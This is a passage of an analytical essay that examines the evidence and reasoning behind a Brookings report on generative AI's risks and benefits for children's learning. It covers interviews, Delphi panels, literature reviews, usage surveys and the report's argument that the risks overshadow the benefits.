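The number of interviews is much less of a problem if their purpose is to discover things. If 5% of students have had some odd or troubling experience with a chatbot, a random group of 68 students would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. A purposive sample can improve those odds, because the researchers can go straight to the people likely to know, such as a teacher whose students have dyslexia. A breadth of perspectives also helps with discovery, and the National Education Policy Center's summary of Penuel's review lists it among the report's strengths.

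Interviews can also suggest how a harm comes about. In the cycle that Roytburg describes, a student hands a task to AI, gets a better grade and relies on AI more the next time. An end-of-year exam might show that the student had learned less, but it wouldn't show that the school's own grades had rewarded the habit. If that account is right, a school could try to weaken the cycle by changing what it grades. The loss of trust between teachers and students is another example. Concern about cheating is usually about teachers distrusting students, but the interviews found that students also trust teachers less when teachers use AI for lessons and assignments without being open about it. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of students identical comments on their essays and telling only one group that AI wrote them.

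Showing that something is common takes different evidence from showing that it happens, and the report doesn't always distinguish the two. Burns and colleagues describe a "flywheel effect", in which dependence on AI for schoolwork spreads to the rest of a student's life. In a passage reproduced in the English teacher's blog post, they write that parents and teachers "confirm that this phenomenon has already materialized", with students using AI for "everything". Parents and teachers can confirm that they have seen students do this, but not how many students do it or that the dependence began with schoolwork.

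The report takes its numbers from an American survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology. According to Michigan Public, the survey asked high school students whether they "or someone they know" had turned to AI for friendship or romance. *About AI and Kids* presents the results as though 42% of students were themselves turning to AI for friendship and 19% for romance. But if one student in a class of 25 had an AI girlfriend and the other 24 knew about it, all 25 could truthfully answer yes.

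Causes are even harder to establish. The teacher who said that students can't reason was presumably comparing them with earlier students, or with her memory of them. But AI isn't the only difference between the two groups. Many of today's teenagers missed months of school during the pandemic and have had smartphones since they were small, and a teacher can't separate these influences from the effect of AI by watching her own class. Some teachers can't even make this comparison. The English teacher who welcomed the report in a blog post as support for their own experience started work about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so has almost no experience of teaching students who couldn't use it.

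## Expert focus groups, consultations and the Delphi panel

Besides interviewing students, parents and teachers, Brookings held focus groups with 71 experts, consulted 232 other people and ran a Delphi panel of 21. These participants could explain things that a student or parent couldn't, such as what an education ministry can afford or how a company designs a chatbot. Readers can't easily judge how much these views add, because Brookings doesn't name the participants in its slides or on its web pages, and some of them may have helped to shape the study.

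### Who took part, and in what format

On the task force's page, Brookings gives a single list of everyone its researchers spoke to. It includes students, teachers, parents, experts in education and education technology, education and policy leaders, technology developers, funders and researchers. The slides describe the focus group members only as "experts" and the people consulted only as "stakeholders", which could mean anyone with an interest in schools.

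In a focus group, a moderator questions several people together, so they can challenge one another's claims. For example, a developer might say that a filter keeps children safe, and a head teacher might reply that her students got around it in a week.

The study uses "consultation" for its contacts outside the interviews and focus groups. Brookings doesn't define the term in the slides or on the task force's page, so it could mean a long call with a minister, a workshop or a few comments after a talk. Consultations were the largest group, slightly larger than the interviews. Some of the people consulted may have volunteered, because Brookings ended its 2024 announcement by inviting readers and their organizations to email their insights.

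The researchers may not have kept the formats entirely separate. Winthrop mentioned "focus groups with students and parents and teachers" in AI for Education's webinar, although the slides list only experts under that heading. She also described interviewing an American school superintendent in a politically mixed district. He had spent two years negotiating which books and lessons his schools would use, and he was going back to primary sources because he couldn't trust what AI produced.

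### Overlap with the task force

The task force framed the study around risks before the fieldwork began, so its members' opinions are not independent evidence for the conclusion. It is unclear how many of them were also participants, but there are several signs that some were.

Brookings describes the task force as "education leaders and artificial intelligence experts" and the Delphi panel as "education leaders and AI specialists", so the panelists could have been task force members or outsiders with similar jobs. Winthrop also said in the webinar that the task force "had hundreds of people involved", which makes sense only if she was counting people who took part in the research. A steering committee member's remark that "our kids" use AI even if "our students" don't also appears in the slides as evidence, in the same format as the quotations from teachers and students.

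Suppose one member suggests during the premortem that AI will destroy trust between teachers and students. She repeats the point in a focus group, rates it as serious on the Delphi panel and approves of the passage about it in the draft. Four parts of the study would appear to agree, but all of them would depend on one person's opinion.

Research by task force members is less of a problem. Winthrop cited an experiment in which Mishra, a member, and his colleagues gave ChatGPT the same student essay twice and asked for feedback, saying once that the writer liked rap and once that the writer liked classical music. By her account, the supposed classical fan got more sophisticated comments, written a full grade level higher. Anyone can repeat the experiment, so its value doesn't depend on Mishra's role in the project, though his role may help explain why the Brookings team featured it.

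### How the Delphi method works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s as a forecasting tool. The logician Olaf Helmer was one of its inventors. The idea is that a group will judge better if its members exchange reasons in a structured way than if they sit around a table and talk. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organizers send each panelist the same questions.
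2. The panelists answer separately and anonymously, usually giving their reasons.
3. The organizers send everyone a summary of the ratings and the reasons, without names.
4. The panelists keep or revise their ratings.
5. The organizers repeat the process until they have completed a set number of rounds or the answers meet a rule for consensus.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a simple rule for consensus in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A panel reached consensus on a rating when 90% of its members were within one point of the median (the middle answer). In the made-up example below, ten panelists rate, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (very serious), the risk that students will stop learning to write because chatbots do it for them.

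| Panelist | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The median in the first round is 4. Seven of the ten ratings are between 3 and 5, short of the 90% needed for consensus. The panelists then read the summary. B and C are impressed by a comment that students who can't write a paragraph by hand are already reaching the final year of school. H learns that some schools have gone back to writing in class, and lowers her rating. In the second round, nine of the ten ratings are within a point of the median, so the organizers declare a consensus.

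The median is 4 in both rounds, so the panel's central judgment hasn't changed. The ratings have only moved closer together.

Some versions of the method depart from these steps. In wideband Delphi, which software engineers use to estimate how much work a project will take, the panelists discuss their estimates between rounds. Real-time Delphi has no rounds, and panelists can change their answers at any time as they watch the group's results. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "Delphi panel" whether the members were anonymous or how often they answered.

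### What is known about the Brookings panel

Brookings refers to "Delphi panels" in the plural, so there may have been more than one session or group. In the slides, the summary and the web pages, Brookings doesn't give the questions, the number of rounds, the consensus rule or the ratings, or explain what the panel changed in the findings.

The Delphi panel probably didn't produce the study's final judgment, although AVID Open Access suggests it did by writing that the researchers "pulled this all together using a Delphi panel". The panel finished in August, while interviews and consultations continued for at least another month. Winthrop credits the conclusion to a long period of "sense making" and doesn't mention the panel when describing that period. The chart of risks has separate figures for students, parents, teachers and experts, but none for the panel.

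It isn't clear what the panel's 21 members did, so the panel's existence shouldn't add much to anyone's confidence in the conclusion. If they rated a list of risks, they would have helped the authors decide which to emphasize. If they commented on possible remedies, they would mostly have influenced the 12 recommendations. If they voted on whether the risks were greater than the benefits, the result would bear directly on the headline, and a split of 11 to 10 would mean something very different from 20 to 1.

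### A better-documented Delphi study

The study by Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, shows how much a Delphi study can disclose. In late 2025 they put three rounds of questions to 272 AI experts, from 37 countries according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose three top concerns from the full list.

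The researchers defined each level of the severity scale, which ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated the probability of each level twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and then assuming they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

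The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new precautions were taken. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, had the highest estimate at 21.5%, which fell to about 12% with practical precautions. The five risks with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little.

Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, the category closest to Brookings' main worry, came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th for severity. This doesn't refute Brookings, because these AI experts were considering society as a whole, and a scale that ends in a million deaths is badly suited to a slow decline in children's writing. But it shows how much a ranking depends on who is asked and what scale they use. In Brookings' own study, too, experts mentioned cognitive harm far less often than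 students did.

Saeri and colleagues published their data, their risk definitions and the experts' reasons. They also disclosed that Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. They name many of the panelists as co-authors, so participants and authors overlap in this study too, although they credit the design and analysis to a core team of five.

The written reasons also showed that the experts had interpreted one of the 24 risks differently. It concerned the welfare of AI systems themselves, and some experts were thinking of harm to machines while others were thinking of harm to people. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts. A question about whether AI's risks to students "overshadow" its benefits could easily have the same problem. One panelist might compare the number of children affected, another might give most weight to the worst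 harms, and a third might think only of the children who already have AI.

Brookings could also have borrowed the two scenarios by asking panelists to rate each risk twice, with and without the recommendations. The ratings would have shown where panelists expected the recommendations to help, though only roughly. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may have had different precautions in mind, because the description of the second scenario was deliberately short.

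### What agreement among experts shows

Panelists can change their ratings because they have learned something or because they don't want to disagree with the group. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, since nobody has to contradict a famous professor in public, but it doesn't remove that pressure, because the summary still shows each member what the majority thinks.

In the example above, panelist A might be the only one who has run a trial of chatbots in writing lessons. She found little harm and rated the risk 1, then moved to 2 after seeing that most of the others had chosen 4 or 5. B and C also changed their ratings. The panel met its rule for consensus, but its ratings may have become less accurate. Readers could tell whether this had happened only if the organizers published the ratings from both rounds and the reasons for the changes.

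Some agreement also follows from how medians work. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap arises because a median at the top of the scale requires about half the panel or more to have chosen the same answer. People probably also agree more about extreme cases.

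Even real agreement among experts only shows what they believe. Saeri and colleagues write that their probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Readers can at least check a forecast later against what happened. But the statement "The risks overshadow the benefits" has no date and no agreed measure, so a panel that endorsed it could never be clearly wrong.

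Brookings' panel was also small. Even if Brookings had chosen the 21 members at random and 15 of them had agreed with the headline, the share of all education leaders and AI specialists who agreed could have been anywhere from about 52% to 91%. If the panel was split evenly between the two professions, each had about ten members, so replacing a few AI specialists with child psychologists might also have changed the result. A well-chosen panel of 21 can still point out weak arguments and missing risks, and the members' reasons are more useful for that than their votes.

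### The steering committee's comments

In the slides, Brookings calls the steering committee's comments on the September draft "structured feedback" but doesn't say who was on the committee, what its members objected to or what the authors changed. The authors had until December to finish the report, so they had time to revise it substantially.

Advisers of this kind can be very useful because they know what the project is for and may notice that a recommendation would be unaffordable or illegal in some countries. But a steering committee normally helps guide a project, so its members have a stake in the result. In academic peer review, an editor chooses specialists who had no part in the work. They can recommend rejecting it, and the authors usually have to answer their criticisms before publication. Peer reviewers also miss plenty of errors, but they have less reason to accept the project's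 starting assumptions. Neither of the schedules Brookings published includes an outside review.

The National Education Policy Center, which commissions independent reviews of think tank reports, published Penuel's review in March 2026, two months after the report came out. According to the summary, he found little clarity about who should carry out the 12 recommendations and little guidance on how to implement or evaluate them. The steering committee had seen the recommendations six months before the review and may have raised the same objections.

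## The review of more than 400 studies

Brookings collected opinions about AI through interviews and expert panels. Its literature review could also supply measurements, such as test scores from other researchers' experiments. How many it supplied depends on which studies Brookings read and which results it used.

### What the authors read

Brookings says the review ran from January to October 2025 and covered "over 400 articles and studies". If the five authors split the reading evenly, each had about 80 items, or eight a month, which left time to read them carefully. The slides, summary and web pages don't list the databases searched, the search terms, the languages or years covered, the rules for including a study, or how many items the authors found and rejected.

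The NPR story on the report, which the Boston broadcaster GBH also carried, refers to "hundreds of research articles", but some of the sources that Brookings cites are not research. The brief of recommendations that Brookings published in March 2026 has its own reference list, in alphabetical order. Its first 33 entries, from the 5Rights Foundation to Common Sense Media, are of these types:

| Type of source | Number |
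|---|---|
| Reports and guides from organizations and governments | 12 |
| Journal articles and conference papers | 8 |
| Books and book chapters | 4 |
| Newspaper, radio and magazine articles | 4 |
| Blogs and company posts | 4 |
| Preprints | 1 |

Only two of the eight journal articles and conference papers appear from their titles to be about generative AI. One is a manifesto about teaching and the other looks at AI lesson plan generators, so probably neither measured what children learned. The other six include a trial of group exercise for four- and five-year-olds and a 2018 article on classroom dialogue.

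This sample is rough because the brief's sources support recommendations, and the full report may rely more on journals where it describes harms. Burns or Winthrop wrote or co-wrote five of the 33 items, partly because the sample includes everyone whose name begins with B. All 33 are in English, including two on AI lessons in Chinese schools, which come from the Australian government and a teacher-training college. More than half date from 2024 or 2025. Two have access dates in December 2025, so the authors were still consulting sources after the review officially ended.

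Sources outside the journals are often the right ones to use, as when a ministry's own document shows what its curriculum contains. Such sources are weaker evidence for claims about what works. In its summary, for example, Brookings writes that research shows technology improves education most when it is part of a well-designed strategy. The endnote cites a newsletter post by Philippa Hardman about AI in "L&D" (learning and development), which usually means training at work. The claim is sensible, but a post about workplace training is weak evidence for a claim about schools.

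### The same 400 items, reviewed in two ways

In a systematic review, reviewers publish their search method, fix the rules for including studies and rate the quality of each one. In a narrative review, they select and discuss studies by judgment. Two narrative reviewers who want to know whether chatbots reduce what secondary school students learn could therefore select different studies from the same 400 items.

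A systematic reviewer writes the rules for choosing studies before reading any of them. A study must involve students under 18, use generative AI, have a comparison group and test the students without AI afterward. Two people apply these rules separately to every item and settle their disagreements. They drop a study of mobile internet because it isn't about AI, an opinion survey because it has no test, and an experiment on university students because they are too old. Perhaps a dozen studies are left. The reviewer rates each for problems such as small samples and students who dropped out, then reports all the results, including conflicting ones. Another team could follow the same rules to check whether it selects the same studies.

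The narrative reviewer sorts the items by theme and picks the ones that best explain each theme. The reviewer can keep the mobile internet study, the survey and the university experiment, and can also discuss topics that few experiments cover, such as trust between teachers and students or the history of failed classroom technology. But a reader can't tell whether the studies in the text are typical of the 400, or whether the reviewer looked harder for evidence on one side.

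Strict rules about evidence can exclude most of the papers in a review. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues at Stanford started with 818 papers relevant to AI in schools. A language model first screened them for strong causal evidence, using the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that rates education research. Researchers then checked the papers it had selected. Only 20 met the standards, or about one in 40. At that rate, about ten of Brookings' 400 items would qualify.

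Fesler and colleagues' review also had gaps. About 87% of its papers came from a single preprint server, and the search missed studies that didn't use the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Fesler and colleagues disclose both limitations, so readers can guess which studies are missing. They also warn against discarding descriptive studies, which can reveal unintended consequences and explain why a tool works in one school but not in another.

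Brookings' review, as its public documents describe it, looks much more like the narrative kind. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, objects that the report does not systematically weigh its evidence. A narrative review suits a premortem, which needs a wide range of possible harms and some idea of how each might happen. It is less suited to deciding whether the harms outweigh the benefits, because that requires knowing how large and how certain each effect is.

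Two figures for the time AI saves teachers show the difference. According to fitzyhistory, the report cites a British study in which ChatGPT cut teachers' planning time by 31%, and a Gallup survey that put the saving at nearly six hours a week. The British study is almost certainly the English trial that Fesler and colleagues include among their 20 papers. In that trial of 259 science teachers, the 31% amounted to 25 minutes a week, so the Gallup figure is about 14 times as large. The trial covered only preparing lessons and resources, while the Gallup figure presumably includes other work and rests on teachers' own estimates. A systematic reviewer would have had to address that gap before deciding how large the benefit was.

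### Three claims and the studies behind them

Brookings uses the 3G study by Jain and Stemper to support its premise that technology doesn't improve education merely by being there. The two economists compared the spread of mobile networks with the test results of 2.5 million 15-year-olds. They found that 3G lowered scores and weakened students' social ties and sense of belonging, according to Brookings.

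Suppose that average scores fall from 500 to 490 in a region that gets 3G, and from 500 to 496 over the same years in a region that doesn't. The first region would probably have lost about four points even without 3G, so the estimated effect of 3G is a loss of the other six. This method is much better than looking at one region and attributing the whole fall to phones. The estimate can still be wrong if something else changed at the same time in the places that got 3G, such as a rush of families into growing cities.

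The study measured what children had learned, on a scale few others match. But its data end in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show the effects of generative AI. It also isn't really about technology in schools, since phone companies built the networks for their customers and not for teaching. The result fits a warning about technology that reaches children without any plan for their education. Support for the claim that spending on classroom technology often disappoints has to come from other sources in the summary, such as UNESCO's work on school closures during the pandemic.

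The second claim, under the heading "Changing socialization" in Brookings' slides, is that one in three American teenagers "say they like talking to an AI friend equally or more than a human". The slide cites Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about technology. In 2025, its researchers Michael Robb and Supreet Mann published a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, conducted that April and May. This survey does concern generative AI and children, but not schools.

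"Equally or more" groups teenagers who prefer the chatbot with those who have no preference. The result also depends on who answered the question, since someone who has never talked to an AI companion can't compare it with a friend. In the survey, 72% of the teenagers had used one at least once. If only they answered, one in three of them would be 24% of all the teenagers surveyed.

The number also depends on what counts as an AI friend, and it is far higher if a survey includes personal conversations with general assistants as well as companion apps. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for *Talking to machines* (2026). About 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, but only 8% had used a companion designed for emotional support, according to The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*. More than half were turning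 to these tools for personal or emotional support, so many children evidently confide in products that weren't designed as companions.

A single survey also can't show that AI has changed how teenagers socialize, which is what the slide's heading implies. Teenagers who were already lonely may like chatbots more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same teenagers before and after they started using AI companions.

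The third claim is that students lose the ability to think when they hand their thinking to a chatbot, a practice psychologists call cognitive offloading. In the brief, Brookings writes that language models usually answer a prompt in a single step, "inducing passivity and cognitive offloading that undermines learning for many students". In that sentence, Brookings cites a 2024 paper by Wan and colleagues after describing how the models answer, but gives no separate source for the harm to students.

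The full report begins its description of this risk with what "study participants view" as its cause. Those opinions may be right, but experiments are needed to test them. Winthrop quotes the passage in Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting*, where she also writes that she had consistently been troubled by how to describe the danger to children's thinking accurately.

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. Neither Brookings' slides nor its summary cites it, but it shows what a relevant experiment can and can't contribute. Participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Some switched conditions in a later session. Fesler and colleagues report that writing with ChatGPT was associated with less brain activity and weaker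 recall. Afterward, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote from their own essays, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT* reports 54 participants, so three equal groups would have had 18 people each, and the 83% and 11% would be 15 people and two. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, even with such small groups. But people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write, and that doesn't show they have become worse at writing. The later session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, was a better test, but only 18 people took part.

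The participants were university students and staff, not children. On the experiment's website, Kosmyna and colleagues ask readers to treat their conclusions as preliminary and note that the participants came from a few institutions very close together. fitzyhistory quotes the Brookings report as saying that students "are not mini-professionals", because their brains are still developing and they lack adults' skill at monitoring their own thinking. If that is right, ChatGPT could do more harm to a 12-year-old than to a graduate student, and the experiment's results may not apply to children.

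### Surveys of children's AI use

Brookings collected surveys from seven countries to show how widespread AI has become. Each survey is useful on its own, but together they don't form a ranking of the countries.

| Country | Ages | What the survey counted | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 13–19 | Had ever used ChatGPT | 95% | 2024 |
| Australia | 14–17 | Had ever used a generative AI tool | 94% | 2025 |
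| United States | 13–17 | Had used generative AI in their personal life | 91% | 2025 |
| Singapore | 13–17 | Used generative AI at least once a week | 80% | 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 13–18 | Had ever used generative AI | 67% | 2025 |
| Argentina | 9–17 | Had ever used ChatGPT | 58% | 2024 |
| Taiwan | Junior and senior high school | Used AI at least once a week | 58% | 2025 |

The figure is 58% in both Argentina and Taiwan, but their levels of use are probably very different. In Argentina, a nine-year-old who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as a 17-year-old who uses it every evening. In Taiwan, only weekly users count, so the share who have ever used AI is probably a good deal higher. The Taiwanese survey also covered AI in general, which could include tools that don't generate anything.

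A few comparisons are still possible. Anyone who uses AI every week has used it at least once, so at least 80% of the teenagers in Singapore's sample had used it, compared with 67% in Britain's. The Singapore survey is also a year older, so if use was growing, the figures understate the gap. But the surveys may have recruited teenagers differently, and online surveys tend to miss those who are rarely online.

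Reported AI use varies widely with age, even within one country. The table gives 94% for Australians aged 14 to 17 in 2025, while eSafety found 78% for AI assistants a year later. The later survey included children as young as ten and asked about a narrower set of tools, so the lower figure almost certainly doesn't mean that Australian children gave up AI. Surveys of teenagers also miss younger users. In Singapore, over half of eight-year-olds have now used AI, according to The Star's *Study finds that over half of eight-year-olds in Singapore have used AI* (2026).

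How often children use AI matters more for their learning than whether they have ever tried it. Gallagher (2026) reports in *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* that 86% of the 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 surveyed for Common Sense Media's 2026 census used or interacted with AI platforms, but only about one in four did so every day. Estimates of use also depend on whom researchers ask. In a survey of American and Australian families by the nonprofit Family Online Safety Institute, 38% of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had (FOSI, 2026).

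Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking the same questions everywhere. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports a single survey in which 46% of Brazilian teenagers and 36% of American teenagers used chatbots daily. These figures are easier to compare because both groups answered the same question, and they don't fit the usual assumption that richer countries lead.

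Six of the seven countries in Brookings' table are rich, and the seventh, Argentina, is middle-income. In the countries UNICEF surveyed, around half of internet-using children had not used AI, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *AI Brief 2026* (2026). Where the fewest children used it, many didn't know what it was. Brookings discusses unequal access elsewhere in its study, but a reader who saw only the table would think nearly all the world's teenagers already used AI.

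### Little long-term evidence, and older models

Burns and colleagues acknowledge a shortage of long-term evidence. Piedmont Exedra points out that this makes decisions difficult for schools, which have to make them anyway. In its brief, Brookings separately recommends more research, with studies that follow children over time and continue after a project's funding ends. It also says that researchers have paid too little attention to teachers' experience and need to find out which children are most at risk and under what conditions.

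The review could hardly have included much long-term evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three years before the review ended, so a child who was 11 at its release was 13 or 14 when the review ended. Nobody could have followed children who grew up with chatbots through secondary school. Other reviewers have found the same shortage. *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools*, a chapter published by Stanford, describes the evidence as thin but growing, with many studies that cover only short-term use and take place in universities or outside the United States.

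The claim that AI undermines children's "foundational development" concerns effects over years. Brookings had to infer it from short studies, older technologies such as 3G, and what teachers and students said. Reviewing another 400 studies would not have solved this problem, because even a large literature can consist mostly of surveys, opinion pieces and experiments that last an afternoon.

Research also takes so long to publish that any review describes older models than the ones students are using when it comes out. A team might design an experiment around the current chatbot in spring, run it in the autumn term, analyze the results over the winter and post a preprint the next summer. A journal might publish it a year after that. A reviewer then needs months to read it and write about it.

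Some real delays are longer. At least four of the 14 student studies that Fesler and colleagues accepted used versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. One of the four, a study of 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England, is dated 2026. Surveys are quicker, but they too are soon out of date. The psychologist who writes as technosapiens makes this complaint about figures on children's AI use in *New data*, and welcomes Common Sense Media's plan to repeat its census over several years.

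It is unclear which way the delay biases the evidence. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can explain fractions more patiently, so old experiments may understate how well AI can teach. Newer models can also write more convincing essays, so those experiments may also understate how much work students can avoid. Better models don't shorten the delay, and following children for longer extends it. A study that began with ten-year-olds in 2025 and tested them at 18 would measure the long-term effects that Brookings wants to know about, but its results would come out in 2033 and describe children who had started with the chatbots of 2025.

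Some findings should last longer than others. Fesler and colleagues expect findings about how a tool's design affects learning, such as whether it gives hints or full answers, to apply across settings because they probably reflect how people think. A student who copies an answer skips the work of finding it, whichever model produced it. Findings about how often a chatbot gets algebra wrong, or how many 13-year-olds have tried one, go out of date much sooner.

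## How the authors concluded that risks overshadow benefits

With little long-term evidence available, Burns and colleagues reached their verdict mainly by argument. They combined what participants told them with assumptions about how children develop and what schools are for. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Children's ability to learn depends on their cognitive, social and emotional development together.
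2. Schools serve social, civic and economic purposes as well as academic ones.
3. Technology doesn't improve education merely by being there.
4. Generative AI offers six kinds of benefit and poses six kinds of risk.
5. AI enriches learning when it strengthens the instructional core, which is the interaction of learners, educators, content and parents. It diminishes learning when it weakens that interaction.
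6. The benefits seem to come from "narrow" uses of AI and the risks from "wide" ones, which children now meet everywhere.
7. The risks damage the capacities and relationships that students need in order to gain the benefits.
8. So, at this point, the risks overshadow the benefits.

The conclusion that risks overshadow benefits depends most on the claim about damaged capacities. Without that claim, the authors would have a list of benefits and a list of risks but no way to compare them.

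### What the premises add

In the official summary, Brookings bases the first premise on decades of developmental research. Language and executive function (the mental skills of planning, paying attention and resisting impulses) help children get along with others. Control over their emotions affects how well they concentrate and persist, and relationships motivate them to learn. A chatbot that a 14-year-old confides in can therefore affect her schooling even if she never uses it for schoolwork.

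The second premise is broad. Schools teach children to settle disagreements and to live with people unlike themselves, and they look after children while parents work. This gives the authors more places to look for harms, and should do the same for benefits. Yet none of their six benefit headings is social, emotional or civic, while two of their six risk headings are trust and social and emotional development.

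In its third premise, Brookings rejects the idea that adopting a technology is progress in itself and that schools without it will fall behind. It believes this idea is now driving AI into schools. In its view, technology helps most when developers build on the science of learning and on ethical principles, schools and families cooperate, the tools support good teaching and human relationships, and teachers and students understand the benefits and harms. Probably few schools met all four conditions in 2025, so anyone who accepts this premise is already partway to concluding that the risks overshadow the benefits.

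### The six benefits and six risks

The headings below come from the slides by Brookings, with some of the examples the authors give under each.

| | Heading | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Access | Individual attention in crowded classrooms, teaching where resources are short |
| Benefit | Time savings | Faster planning and paperwork, with the saved time going to students |
| Benefit | Learning outcomes | Help with reading and with stages of writing |
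| Benefit | Personalization | Programs and tutors that adapt to each student |
| Benefit | Accessibility | Support for students with disabilities and neurodivergent students |
| Benefit | Assessment | Automatic marking, predictions of who needs support |
| Risk | Cognitive development | Cognitive offloading, disengagement, weaker reading, writing and critical thinking |
| Risk | Social and emotional development | Addictive intimacy with chatbots, manipulation, loneliness |
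| Risk | Trust | Suspicion between teachers and students, more faith in AI than in people |
| Risk | Safety | Data harvesting, breaches, sexualized content, surveillance |
| Risk | Dependence | Loss of autonomy and agency |
| Risk | Inequality | Divides by income, place, language and the accuracy of the tools |

The equal numbers of benefits and risks don't mean much, because dependence and cognitive offloading overlap heavily, as do personalization and learning outcomes. Equity appears as both a benefit and a risk. AI could bring lessons to some of the estimated 250 million young people who, according to Piedmont Exedra, lack reliable access to educational content. But the free tools that poorer schools rely on are also the least accurate, and Winthrop told NPR that schools had never before had to pay more for more accurate information.

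Time savings benefit teachers first. Students gain only if teachers spend the saved time on them rather than on larger classes or extra paperwork. The authors' heading refers to time "reinvested" in students.

### The instructional core as a test

To decide whether a given use of AI is good for learning, Brookings examines its effect on the people and material involved in teaching. The authors borrow the framework from a 2020 work by Vegas and Winthrop and ask about participation, capabilities and interaction. Their presenter's notes give these examples:

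| AI's effect on | Enriches learning | Diminishes learning |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Children in remote areas can take part in lively lessons | Students become more disengaged |
| Capabilities | Second-language learners understand more of what they read | AI does the work, so students think less |
| Interaction | Assessments help teachers respond to students who are struggling | Teachers and students stop trusting each other |

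The test is more useful than asking whether AI is good or bad, because a school can apply it to one product at a time. Mishra, who served on the task force, particularly liked this part of the work. He thinks the authors went beyond generic warnings by explaining that the risks are growing because AI weakens the contact between student, teacher and content.

The test gives the direction of an effect but not its size. For example, a program that marks practice essays overnight increases a teacher's capabilities by saving her three hours a week. If students decide that nobody reads their work, it also reduces interaction. Under the slides' wording, the program would then both enrich and diminish learning, and the authors give no rule there for weighing one effect against the other. The net effect may depend on whether the teacher spends the three hours talking to students about their drafts.

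### "Narrow" and "wide" use

In the slides, Brookings says that the benefits "appear to accrue" from narrow AI use and the risks from wide use. "Narrow" here describes how people use AI, whereas computer scientists usually use "narrow AI" to mean a system that does one job, such as reading X-rays.

Winthrop explained the distinction in an interview with Education Week (Vilcarino, 2026, *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*). She said AI helps students when its power is "held back" and schools combine it with vetted content and good teaching. Her example is a student who has read a textbook paragraph several times without understanding it and asks for a different explanation. Wide use, by contrast, is "unscaffolded, open-ended" interaction with chatbots or companions, with no set task or limit.

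A student can switch between using AI to learn and using it to avoid learning within minutes. She might ask a chatbot to explain photosynthesis again, then paste in the worksheet and hand in the answers it gives. That evening, she might complain to it about her parents. Figures on how many students use AI can't separate these uses. Vilcarino cites College Board surveys in which 69% of high school students regularly used AI tools to find information and 54% used them to answer questions, but students could do either to learn or to avoid learning.

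The distinction also has exceptions. Students told the researchers they resented AI grading, even though it is a narrow use under a teacher's control. A school can also buy a tutor with vetted content from a company that harvests data. In the other direction, isolated girls in Afghanistan with few alternatives have used chatbots for a fairly wide range of purposes, including tutoring and emotional support, which fitzyhistory counts among the successes in the report. Given these exceptions, the claim should not be much stronger than "appear to accrue."

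### Why the authors put the risks first

On the report's web page, Brookings says the risks overshadow the benefits because the two "differ in nature". It says the risks undermine children's foundational development and "may prevent the benefits from being realized".

The summary uses trust as an example. AI can weaken trust between teachers and students, and without trust, even good AI teaching materials are less useful. Imagine a history teacher who uses AI to produce a reading passage at each student's level and detailed comments on every essay. Her students suspect that she hasn't read their work, so they skim the comments. Meanwhile, she spends her evenings looking for proof that a chatbot wrote half the essays. The students learn little from the passages and comments, even if the material is excellent.

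The example works because this benefit depends on the relationship that the harm damages. Other benefits depend on it less or not at all. A child with aphasia can speak through a synthetic copy of her own voice whether or not her classmates cheat. A teacher who translates a letter to parents in two minutes saves time whatever her students think of her. "May prevent" is therefore accurate for only some of the benefits.

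A more serious difficulty is that some of the benefits are foundational too. A child who learns to read with an AI tutor gains a skill she needs for almost everything else at school, and a girl whose government has shut her school may owe much of her secondary education to lessons that teachers prepared with AI. Benefits and risks therefore don't differ in nature as sharply as the authors suggest. Whether the risks overshadow the benefits depends on which are larger and more common, and we can't tell that from their nature.

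In a commentary on the findings, Brookings makes the separate claim that the risks are different in kind from the problems of earlier educational technologies. This may well be true, since a chatbot can tell a lonely teenager that it understands him and a calculator can't. But a new risk can still be small, so novelty has no bearing on whether the risks exceed AI's benefits.

### What it would take to cancel the gain

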